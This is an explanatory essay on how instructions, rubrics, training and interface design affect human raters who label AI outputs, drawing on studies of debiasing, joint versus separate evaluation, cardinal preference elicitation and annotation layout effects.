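A game with personal feedback is expensive to build, so Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, asked whether people could learn by watching somebody else. In the first experiment, 277 people took tests of three biases, including anchoring, before and after one of four activities: playing a similar game, watching another person's game live on their own screen, watching a 30-minute instructional video, or taking a short break. The table shows each group's average improvement divided by the standard deviation of that improvement, so a value of 1 means that the average gain was as large as the spread of gains across people.

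| | Less biased judgments | Better at identifying biases |
|---|---|---|
| Short break | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Instructional video | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| Watching the game | 1.86 | 1.26 |
| Playing the game | 2.00 | 1.35 |

Watching someone play the game worked nearly as well as playing it, whether the observed player did well or badly. Developers could perhaps train new raters by having them watch a colleague's practice session, including the corrections. The video group learned the most about identifying biases but improved its judgments less than the two game groups. Screening raters by their ability to name errors may therefore select for the wrong skill. However, the game lasted about twice as long as the video and used different examples, so the format may not explain the whole difference. All these results come from tests taken immediately after the training.

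Two further experiments, with 896 and 494 online participants, taught a single rule, averaging two estimates, in about five minutes. Participants estimated the weight of household objects, saw what they took to be another person's estimate, and could then revise their own. Some read a paragraph explaining why averaging usually brings people closer to the truth. Others watched a recording of someone averaging, and some did both. Reading and watching each made people average more often, and doing both worked better than reading alone. In the larger experiment, reading had a bigger effect than watching. Like the 1984 instruction to imagine the opposite result, the paragraph gave people a definite step to take.

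People can follow the rule and still be wrong. Combining reading and watching further improved accuracy when an algorithm had generated the other person's estimate so that averaging was bound to help, but averaging in real advice may not help. If a developer trained raters to give more weight to an AI's suggested score, their labels would improve only when the suggestions were good. Otherwise, the raters would be learning to defer to bad suggestions.

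A more recent study, *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), tested a 40-minute session on 71 professionals who assess threats such as floods and pandemics for a European government, and on 118 master's students. The session combined a scripted explanation with a group exercise on the same racing case. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. But everyone received the training, so part of the improvement could have come from retaking the test. In the earlier experiment, retaking it produced a small gain even without training.

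The analysts were also less biased than the students before the session, including on questions outside their field. Differences in age, education or knowledge of biases didn't explain the gap. Developers may therefore benefit from choosing experienced raters, regardless of the training they provide.

### Instructions that come too late

Jurors also make judgments under instruction, and judges sometimes tell them to disregard something they have already heard, such as an improperly obtained confession. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled experiments with mock jurors and found that the forbidden evidence still tended to influence verdicts after the instruction, although jurors seemed more willing to comply when the judge explained the reason. Jurors understand the instruction, but they have already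 used the evidence to make sense of the case, much as people hold on to explanations they built around retracted misinformation.

The same instruction can influence people more if they hear it earlier. Kassin and Wrightsman (1979), in *On the Requirements of Proof*, showed mock jurors a trial and varied when the judge explained the presumption of innocence and the need for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors who heard the explanation before the evidence were less likely to convict than those who heard it afterwards, though fewer convictions don't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts.

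For AI feedback, this suggests giving raters instructions such as "ignore length" or "check the facts before the style" before they see the answers, and explaining the reason for each instruction. By the time raters see a reminder next to the submit button, they have already formed an impression. A rater who knows why the developer wants length ignored may also be more willing to ignore it.

### When the instruction is part of the form

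Instructions are especially hard to separate from the interface in a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that usually describes what earns a high or low score on each.

Hoffman and colleagues tested a form for rating managers that defined each quality and gave examples of effective and ineffective behavior, which is the main content of frame-of-reference training. In a laboratory experiment, people who used this form rated more accurately than a control group and about as accurately as people who had received the training. A field study compared ratings of 131 managers on the old form with ratings of 190 managers on the new one. With the new form, raters distinguished better between qualities such as problem solving and stress tolerance, and their scores contained less random error. The two groups of managers came from different years, so the form may not be the only cause of these improvements.

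This result supports both sides of the argument. Raters needed the standard, as supporters of training say, but they didn't need a course to learn it. Printing the standard on the form also costs less than training when a project has many raters or replaces them often, and raters don't have to remember it. However, a form can't correct a rater who misunderstands its examples, whereas a trainer can do so using practice items.

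Recent AI projects show how an instruction can gradually be built into the interface. Nvidia's 2025 guidelines tied the preference to the helpfulness scores, and raters had to remember and apply that rule. The warnings in the 2026 paper *PrivacyAlign* could alert raters to a contradiction while they were still working on the item. A stricter interface could refuse contradictory labels. The rule might be the same in all three cases, but each version depends less on the rater's memory and effort than the one before.

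Stricter enforcement also makes a bad rule more damaging. For instance, Nvidia's raters would have found it harder to ignore the possibly harmful instruction about coding style if the form had required a style score. Researchers can also train raters to judge according to a particular mathematical model of preference, but this helps only if the model describes what people want. A developer can look for such problems by having a few raters apply a draft rubric to answers of known quality.

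## The case for comparing answers and the case for scoring them one at a time

Raters who know the developer's standard still have to judge how well an answer meets it. Some researchers expect them to do this better when they can compare the answer with another. Others want raters to judge each answer alone, since that is how most users will read it. Researchers also disagree about whether raters should only pick the better answer or also score its quality. Showing raters two answers doesn't settle this second question, because they can still give a score as well as a choice.

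### Differences and levels

The theory of comparative judgment goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, he observed that nobody can directly record the impression that something like a handwriting sample makes on a person. Researchers have to infer it from what the person says, and the same sample may impress the same person more on one occasion than on another.

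Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* expresses this idea as a formula. Each sample has a scale value, S, the impression it makes most often, and a spread, σ, which measures how much that impression varies. If a judge compares two samples many times, then

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x is the rate at which the judge prefers sample 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is 0 if that rate is 50% and 1 if it is about 84%. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. The Bradley-Terry model is similar, but it uses a slightly different curve and leaves out differences in spread.

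Thurstone gave the example of a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both samples. Such moods make r positive. Suppose sample 1 is one unit better than sample 2, and both spreads are one unit. If the judge scores the samples on different days, in unrelated moods, sample 1 gets the higher score about 76% of the time. If the judge compares them in one sitting and r is 0.5, the judge favors sample 1 about 84% of the time. The result improves because part of the error cancels out, even though the judge is no more perceptive.

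This is a narrower claim than the popular one that people judge differences better than levels. The gain depends on r, which Thurstone thought it safe to assume is about zero for complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings. AI answers are at least as complex. He also described an opposite effect, *contrast*, in which an unusually fine sample makes its neighbor look worse and so exaggerates the gap. He expected this effect to be slight for complex items too. Comparison cancels out a rater's constant strictness, but the law alone gives little reason to expect more than that.

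### Qualities that mean little on their own

A stronger argument for comparison is that people often can't tell whether a quality is good or bad until they see another example of it. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a used music dictionary.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
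| **Entries** | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| **Condition** | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

One group saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each, which psychologists call *joint evaluation*. Two other groups each saw only one dictionary, which is *separate evaluation*. Students who saw both offered more for B, the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. This difference was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.1), but the reversal was. Everyone answered in dollars, so the type of response can't explain the reversal.

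Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries has low *evaluability*, meaning that people find it hard to judge without a comparison. In separate evaluation, they rely on whatever is easy to judge, such as the condition of the cover. When they see both dictionaries, they can judge each number of entries against the other.

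In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries the students offered:

| | 70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | 10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
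| **Students saw both candidates** | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| **Students saw one candidate** | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Most of the change was in the offers to the experienced candidate, which were $6,400 higher when students also saw a candidate who had written only ten programs. Students knew what a good grade average was, but had little idea how many KY programs a good programmer would have written.

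The completeness of an AI answer may be similarly hard to evaluate. A rater who reads one summary of a court ruling can see that it is well written but may not realize it omits the dissenting opinion until a second summary mentions it.

However, people can also get a sense of scale without a second option. In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD players. One held more discs, and the other had less distortion, a measure of sound quality that few people know how to interpret. Some students learned that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst.

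| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| **No range given, saw both** | $228 | $204 |
| **No range given, saw one** | $212 | $256 |
| **Range given, saw both** | $222 | $186 |
| **Range given, saw one** | $222 | $177 |

When a single sentence of background told students the range, those who saw only one player gave valuations similar to those of students who saw both. This suggests that improving the guidelines may be an alternative to rebuilding the screen.

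The effect of background information depends on what it covers. Hsee and colleagues also had 294 students rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's score in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing else about the exam rated a score of 1,400 only slightly higher than a score of 1,100 (5.84 against 5.13). Students who knew that the average was 1,250 sorted the scores into good and bad, with ratings of 4.56 and 4.71 for the two scores below the average and 6.40 and 6.84 for the two above it. Only those who knew the best and worst possible scores clearly distinguished all four, with ratings from 3.04 to 8.30. This suggests that an example of an acceptable answer will help raters separate good answers from bad ones, but that they need examples of very good and very bad answers to make finer distinctions.

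Hsee (1998) found that people would pay more for 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a large, underfilled one, but only if they saw one serving at a time. When they saw both, the preference reversed. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated several of the 1998 studies and describe the replication as mostly successful in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about a replication of these studies with 403 participants, reports separate-evaluation effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations in three of them, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. Support was weaker for the other half of the finding, that people prefer the larger option when they see both. The evidence that judging options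 in isolation misleads people is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparison corrects them, and the case for side-by-side rating needs both.

### Judging job candidates alone or in pairs

Nobody can say what a second-hand dictionary is worth, so a reversal in its price doesn't show which display produced the better judgment. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) used a task with a measurable outcome. Students did two rounds of either adding two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Another 554 participants then acted as employers. Each saw the sex and first-round score of one or two students, and could hire a student they had seen or take one at random from the pool. They earned $1 for every correct answer their student gave in the second round.

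The employers knew that the average first-round score was 10, and the students on offer had scored either 10 or 9. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but sex did not. The results for the arithmetic task included this reversal:

| | Hired the woman who scored 10 | Hired the man who scored 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Employers saw one student** | 44% | 65% |
| **Employers saw both students** | 57% | 3% |

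The percentages in the first row come from two different groups of employers, so they can add up to more than 100. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the below-average student in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Employers who saw two students had three options instead of two, so any given student would be hired less often by chance. That can't explain why the higher-scoring woman did better in joint evaluation. In the word task, employers considered past performance whether they saw one student or two, so separate evaluation didn't always make them ignore it.

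These employers had a reference point, which the students pricing CD players lacked until they learned the range. The employers knew that a score of 9 was below average, but many still hired the man who had it. People may not rely on a number even when they have the means to evaluate it.

A smaller experiment helps to explain why. Bohnet and colleagues showed employers the second-round score, which determined their pay, and these employers hired men and women at similar rates. The bias therefore seems to have come from beliefs about how well men and women would do, not from a dislike of hiring either. Employers who couldn't see the score used a candidate's sex to guess it. Raters who can't check the facts in an AI answer may similarly take its polish as a sign that the facts are right.

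Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, explain more precisely what comparison changes. In a typical reversal experiment, two attributes vary at once, so the result can't show whether one gained influence, the other lost it, or both. Li and Hsee varied one attribute at a time and distinguished its evaluability from its *justifiability*, or whether people believe they should base their decision on it. The number of programs a candidate has written is a good reason to hire someone but hard to evaluate alone, so it has more influence in joint evaluation. Membership of a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to notice but a bad reason to reject someone, so it has more influence in separate evaluation. Four experiments supported both predictions.

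If the same holds for AI feedback, comparison should reduce some biases and not others. Most raters would find it hard to defend choosing an answer because it flattered the user, so flattery should sway them less when a plainer answer appears beside the flattering one. But comparison could even strengthen a preference for length, because a rater who believes that longer answers are more thorough has a reason to prefer them, and a short answer alongside makes the difference more obvious. Guidelines can tell raters which reasons count, so a side-by-side display may work better with an explicit rule against rewarding length.

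### Differences that users never see

One argument for scoring answers one at a time is that people usually see only one. A rater who compares two recipes may notice differences that would not have mattered to someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe and was given just one.

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) named this problem and tested for it. 249 students were asked to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus and rate how happy they would feel from 1 to 9. Some students considered four sales figures together, while the others each considered only one.

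| Copies sold | Students saw all four figures | Students saw one figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw only one sales figure were almost equally happy with 80, 160 or 240 copies sold. Comparing the figures made the differences seem much more important. Comparing them did not exaggerate the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies, because people can tell good from bad without a comparison. People comparing options tend to overestimate how much a difference of degree will matter to someone who experiences only one of them, which is called *distinction bias*.

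Another experiment in the same paper resembles a rater's job more closely. Students in China chose between two experiences for other students: writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. The choosers knew that the aim was to make the other students as happy as possible and that those students would never hear about the alternative. Even with this knowledge, about 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, giving too much weight to the chocolate's size. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who had that experience rated it −0.71 on average, while those who had the success and the smaller chocolate rated theirs 2.41.

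Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 online participants. They replicated the poetry result but not the result about reading or copying lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, so they describe the support for distinction bias as mixed. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment.

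Hsee and Zhang recommend that people judge their options in the way they will later experience the one they choose. Their example is a customer who compares two sets of loudspeakers in a shop, buys the one that sounds slightly better, and later moves it to the basement because it is ugly. They suggest that the customer should have listened to each set in a separate room, with a cup of tea in between, and written down an overall impression of each. The equivalent for AI feedback is to show raters each answer separately, preferably with other tasks between two answers to the same prompt.

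They make an exception for decisions that aim at something other than the user's experience. An admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential should compare the applicants, even though nobody will compare each student with the other applicants at college. This exception covers a good deal of AI feedback. If one answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, the error matters even if the user wouldn't have noticed it. Distinction bias is a good reason to be wary of comparing answers on tone, formatting and vocabulary, but a much weaker reason to be wary of comparing them on accuracy.

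### What a choice leaves out

Choosing also discards information. A scale built from comparisons has no fixed zero, as Thurstone noted, so choices alone can't show that both answers were bad. This is easy to fix in a side-by-side display by letting raters reject both answers. The employers who saw two students could turn both down, and 37% of them did. Nvidia's raters had a similar option.

A choice between answers also doesn't record how much better the chosen one is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need this information. They call choices *ordinal* data, because they record only an order, and measures of how much better one answer is *cardinal* data. They prove that no training method using only choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the best available model.

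A developer might have to choose between two models. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B gives slightly better answers to two everyday requests. The table shows how much each improvement is worth to two developers, a hospital and a game studio. The hospital's values follow Whitfill and Slocum's example, and the game studio's are invented for contrast.

| Prompt | Better model | Value to a hospital | Value to a game studio |
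|---|---|---|---|
| Is this drug safe for me? | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Fix the spelling in this email | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Make this invitation livelier | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Better model overall** | | **A, by 99.6** | **B, by 0.1** |

Raters working for the hospital and raters working for the studio would make the same three choices, so the two developers would get identical data. A training method given that data and the same two candidate models has to pick the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the two groups would still agree on which answer is better. They differ only in how much each prompt matters, and nobody has asked them about that.

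Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 prompts while they trained a model on choices. The average fit to the raters' preferences improved, but the fit got worse on 27% of the prompts. Training sacrificed those prompts without any information about which prompts were important.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers can't reliably infer the size of a gap between two answers from how often raters agree on a choice, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious typo, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two gaps would look equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so developers can't measure how often raters agree.

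In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) pointed out that equal preference percentages mean equal gaps in quality only if the samples are equally ambiguous, and he doubted that this was true of written compositions. Suppose sample B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B, but judges disagree more about B than about A, and still more about C. If the disagreement grows by the right amount, 71% of judges will prefer B to A and 71% will prefer C to B, even though the second gap is 50% larger.

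Whitfill and Slocum's proof applies only to choices between two answers to the same prompt. A rater who compared whole models would reveal the trade-off directly, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that this could take weeks. They also mention that choices between lotteries might measure how strong preferences are. For example, a rater could choose between a guaranteed improvement to the invitation and a small chance of fixing the medical answer.

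The proof doesn't favor ordinary scores either. On a scale from 1 to 5, the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, and a step may not mean the same on a medical question as on an invitation. An absolute label gives more information than a choice between answers about whether an answer is good, but it may give just as little about how much that matters.

### Putting a price on the gap

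Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters about money. The rater sees both answers, picks the better one, and enters the most they would be willing to pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar on any prompt, so the amounts should be comparable in a way that scores are not. A reward model then learns to reproduce them:

loss = (predicted gap between the two answers − amount the rater would pay)²

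If the rater would pay $5 and the model's scores for the two answers differ by 2, the loss is 9. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on the amount.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five raters, and the amounts in their examples look sensible. A rater put a high value on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real explanation of data structures, and a very low value on replacing a chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one. The raters said naming an amount made each item take about 6% to 10% longer.

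Nobody paid anything, however. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that people give broadly similar answers about real and imaginary money, but most of that research concerns things people would buy for themselves. A rater has no use for the answer to a stranger's medical question and may struggle to put a price on it. The proof also concerns the developer's priorities, but the form records the rater's. The hospital would have to explain its priorities to its raters, which would again require guidelines and training.

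Raters may also use money differently, since $5 means more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, but if one rater happens to get mostly dangerous errors and another mostly typos, this will make the two sets of errors look similarly serious. On a small set of shared items, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. Each item in the training data had only one rater, so mistakes couldn't be averaged out. The researchers also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, and they kept both kinds.

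Money gives raters a common unit, but Hsee's experiments suggest that a second answer can still change what they notice. His students also answered in dollars, and the amounts changed with the number of dictionaries on the page. A rater who sees two invitations side by side may offer a dollar for a livelier phrase, even though the user would never have noticed its absence.

### Where the two sides differ

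Part of the disagreement is about what the labels are for. If a developer wants users to enjoy the answers, showing raters one answer at a time comes closer to the experience the developer is trying to predict. If the developer wants the answers to be correct, the most important difference may be one that users overlook, and seeing a second answer can help raters find it. Many prompts call for answers that are both enjoyable and correct, so a single display may not suit every question on the form.

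The two sides also differ over whether good guidelines can replace the second answer. Supporters of scoring can point to the CD players, where stating the range of distortion was enough. Supporters of comparison can answer that the employers knew the average and still hired the weaker student. A range is also much easier to give for distortion on CD players than for the quality of summaries of a court ruling, where a rater may not know what is missing.

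Supporters of comparison expect it to make raters notice errors and omissions, while critics expect it to make them notice trivial differences of degree. Both can be right about different pairs of answers. Li and Hsee's work suggests that the outcome depends partly on what raters think they are entitled to reward.

Finally, the two sides disagree about whether raters can report the size of a difference well enough to justify asking. Supporters of simple choices fear that the amounts will be mostly noise, and only measured error rates can show whether they are right. Whitfill and Slocum reply that training will make trade-offs even if the amounts are left out. They accept showing raters two answers but object to recording only a choice. Hsee and Zhang object to showing the second answer at all, so asking for the size of the gap would not address their objection.

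## Whether interface changes outperform instructions when both are tested

Most of the experiments behind these arguments tested only one remedy. Training helped students rate videotaped managers, and seeing two candidates together helped employers choose between them, but the tasks differ too much to tell which remedy a developer should choose. A direct test would give some raters better instructions, some a better interface and some both, with the same items and the same working time. A few experiments meet some of these conditions.

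*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a changed display, a training course and a reworded question would each make raters judge by the standard that the training algorithm assumes they use. All three tests used the same simple driving game.

### Two meanings of "better"

In the game, a vehicle moves around a grid one square at a time. In the simplest version, it loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Raters see two short clips of the vehicle's movements and choose between them, and an algorithm estimates the scoring rules from their choices.

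The two clips below start on the same square, five moves from the goal. The numbers are invented but follow the game's rules.

| | Clip A: three moves away from the goal, collecting two coins | Clip B: three moves toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Score during the clip** | −1 | −3 |
| **Cost of the best route from there** | 7 | 2 |
| **Best possible final score** | 42 | 45 |

Two raters can both understand the game and still disagree. One who considers only what happened in the clip will prefer A, which lost fewer points, while one who considers how well the vehicle was driving will prefer B, which is on course for a higher final score.

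The first standard is *partial return*, the total score during the clip. The second is *regret*, the gap between the best score possible at the start and the best score still possible at the end. Clip A has a regret of 3 and clip B a regret of 0. Either standard can serve as the hidden quality score in the Bradley-Terry model. With partial return, A is 2 points ahead, so the model predicts that raters will choose it 88% of the time. With regret, A is 3 points behind, so the prediction drops to 5%.

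An algorithm that assumes the wrong standard for raters' choices can therefore learn something absurd. Both clips have three moves, so if raters choose B and the algorithm models their choice as a comparison of total points, it will infer that coins are bad.

Most language model training uses judgments of single answers, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say these standards largely coincide. They could differ in longer conversations. Depending on the standard, a rater who sees the first few minutes of two tutoring sessions might prefer the tutor who has already given the solution or the one whose student is closer to finding it.

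### Showing, training and asking

All participants learned the true scoring rules before they rated anything, so the researchers could check every choice against both standards. In the display experiment, the screen showed either each clip's score or its regret, called "opportunity cost". Nobody told the raters to use these figures. A developer couldn't copy this design, because calculating the figures requires the scoring rules that the algorithm is supposed to learn.

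In the training experiment, raters learned to calculate one of the two quantities, studied a worked example, and practiced on pairs of clips with feedback. In the third experiment, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often raters' choices matched the standard that the researchers were aiming for.

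| Change | Intended standard | Raters (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Figures on screen** | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| **Training** | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| **Training, then a new game** | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
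| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| **New question** | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

For partial return, rewording the question achieved about half as much as training, and it took no extra time. But the training experiment also changed the question. Trained raters had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", terms they had just learned. No group answered these explicit questions without the course, so the effect of the course itself is unknown. The display experiment used a different recruitment site, clips and basic question, so its larger gain doesn't show that displaying the figures works better than training.

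The samples were also small. Each rater in the training and question experiments judged 50 pairs, so each group made hundreds of choices, but one unusual person could account for a tenth of them. The researchers also excluded people who failed checks of understanding and attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in ability as well as training.

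Raters may follow the intended standard without agreeing with it. Raters trained in partial return averaged only 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. Those trained in regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. Training can get people to apply a rule they only partly accept, which is useful to a developer who knows which rule is right but risky for one who hopes to learn it from the raters.

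Rewording also had an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, a vehicle can make a good decision and still end up somewhere bad. The researchers asked ten raters "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider where the vehicle ended up. Their choices instead moved significantly closer to regret, a measure of decision quality that excludes luck. The researchers had chosen the questions for the main experiment by voting among themselves, and testing them on raters first might have worked better.

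### What the algorithm learned

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then used the choices to train *reward functions*, the algorithm's estimates of the scoring rules. They counted a reward function as near-optimal if a vehicle following it closed more than 90% of the gap between random driving and the best possible play.

Displaying the figures led to near-optimal results more often, as did rewording the question in the original game. Training in regret also helped. Training in partial return made the results worse, even though it had clearly changed the labels. The paper concludes that all the training improved the reward functions, but its summary of results reports a decline for training in partial return.

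The likely cause was the choice of clips, most of which lasted exactly three moves. If the algorithm adds 2 points to the value of every move, two three-move clips each gain 6 points and the gap between them stays the same. Comparing them therefore can't show whether a move should add or subtract a point, and if moves add points, the vehicle has no incentive to finish. Better instructions couldn't make up for this missing information, but when the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one clip reached the goal early, the algorithm produced near-optimal results more often.

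The training experiment taught and tested raters on the same game, which developers usually can't do. The researchers therefore trained another set of raters on the driving game and had them judge clips from a space game with different scoring rules. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not.

The researchers suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, raters trained in regret averaged 2.4 and those trained in partial return 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to do the calculation. But 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale. Untrained raters also already matched regret in 73% of their choices, which left less room for improvement. People may naturally judge a path by where it is heading, in which case teaching them the arithmetic adds little. Training in regret still led to better reward functions for the new game, so counting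 matches is an imperfect way to judge whether labels are useful for training.

### Considering the opposite or just thinking again

*The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022) came closer to directly comparing a structured task with a plain instruction. Crowd workers read six facts about a criminal defendant and estimated the person's risk of reoffending within two years. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of seven versions of the task.

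In one of the seven versions, workers made an initial estimate, then had to consider the opposite verdict and select the facts that might support it. In another, they had to spend at least 15 seconds evaluating the case in more depth. In a third, workers learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. The first experiment had 949 valid participants, and the second, with a different mix of cases, had 910. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions in either experiment.

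The result is disappointing for both interface changes and instructions, but the task left little room for either to help. Median accuracy stayed below 60% in every group. Six facts about a person may not be enough to predict whether that person will reoffend, however carefully participants consider them. A wrong answer from an AI often contains an error that a rater could find, so a better design has more room to improve accuracy.

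The designs did affect how harsh the workers were. In the first experiment, those told to think again predicted reoffending less often than the control group. In both experiments, workers who saw what most earlier participants had predicted were among the harshest, apparently because they moved toward the majority view. Developers could mistake such a shift for an improvement if they had no correct answers to check it against.

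In the first experiment, the design significantly affected harshness only among workers who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Extra steps may therefore be least helpful for the raters most inclined to answer quickly.

### A required step that discouraged corrections

Some changes to a task can also discourage raters from reporting errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted toward the results, and four of those contained a wrong figure.

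The experiment varied three things independently. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Half saw three correct figures at the start and half saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Participants who had to enter a value marked fewer figures as wrong, missing more errors but also rejecting fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures had a significant effect.

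Whether the required step does harm depends on which mistakes matter. When an AI is usually right, a form that discourages objections could raise accuracy while letting more of the AI's errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those marked as wrong, so that objecting creates no extra work for the first group.

The step is similar to requiring raters to explain a verdict, but it applies to only one of the two verdicts. A rating form that required reasons only for rejections would create the same incentive. Requiring a reason for either verdict would remove the difference in effort, but it would make every item slower to rate.

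Participants' attitudes mattered more than the design. About 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a less favorable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so telling raters to distrust AI may not have the same effect.

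Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions, even though the instructions appeared at the bottom of every screen. Showing people a rule evidently doesn't ensure that they can use it. These results suggest that training, such as practice with feedback, might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

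### One screen or two

Layout can change labels even when everyone has the same instructions. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 crowd workers labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All of them read a tutorial with definitions and examples, which they could consult at any time. The researchers then randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts.

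| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers applied each label least often when both questions appeared on one screen, where they could select either label, both, or "neither". The other layouts made them answer each question in turn. When workers finished all the tweets for one question before starting the other, they applied each label more often if its question came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that workers may have been tired by the second round.

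For offensive language, the differences carried over to models trained on the labels. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label. Models trained on one-screen labels scored 0.772, while those trained on the other layouts scored between 0.792 and 0.802. But the test labels came from all five layouts, four of which used separate screens, which put the one-screen models at a disadvantage. For hate speech, the one-screen models scored within the range of the others.

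The experiment shows that layout can affect labels even when definitions are clear. It doesn't show which layout a developer should use, because nobody knows which labels were correct. More hate-speech labels may mean that workers noticed more hate speech, or that a screen devoted to it made them suspicious of harmless tweets.

### Ratings as survey answers

Survey researchers expect effects like these. Kern and colleagues mention the classic finding that people respond differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. On this view, the guidelines, the question and the layout are all parts of one measuring instrument, and a developer needs to find out which part is causing the problem.

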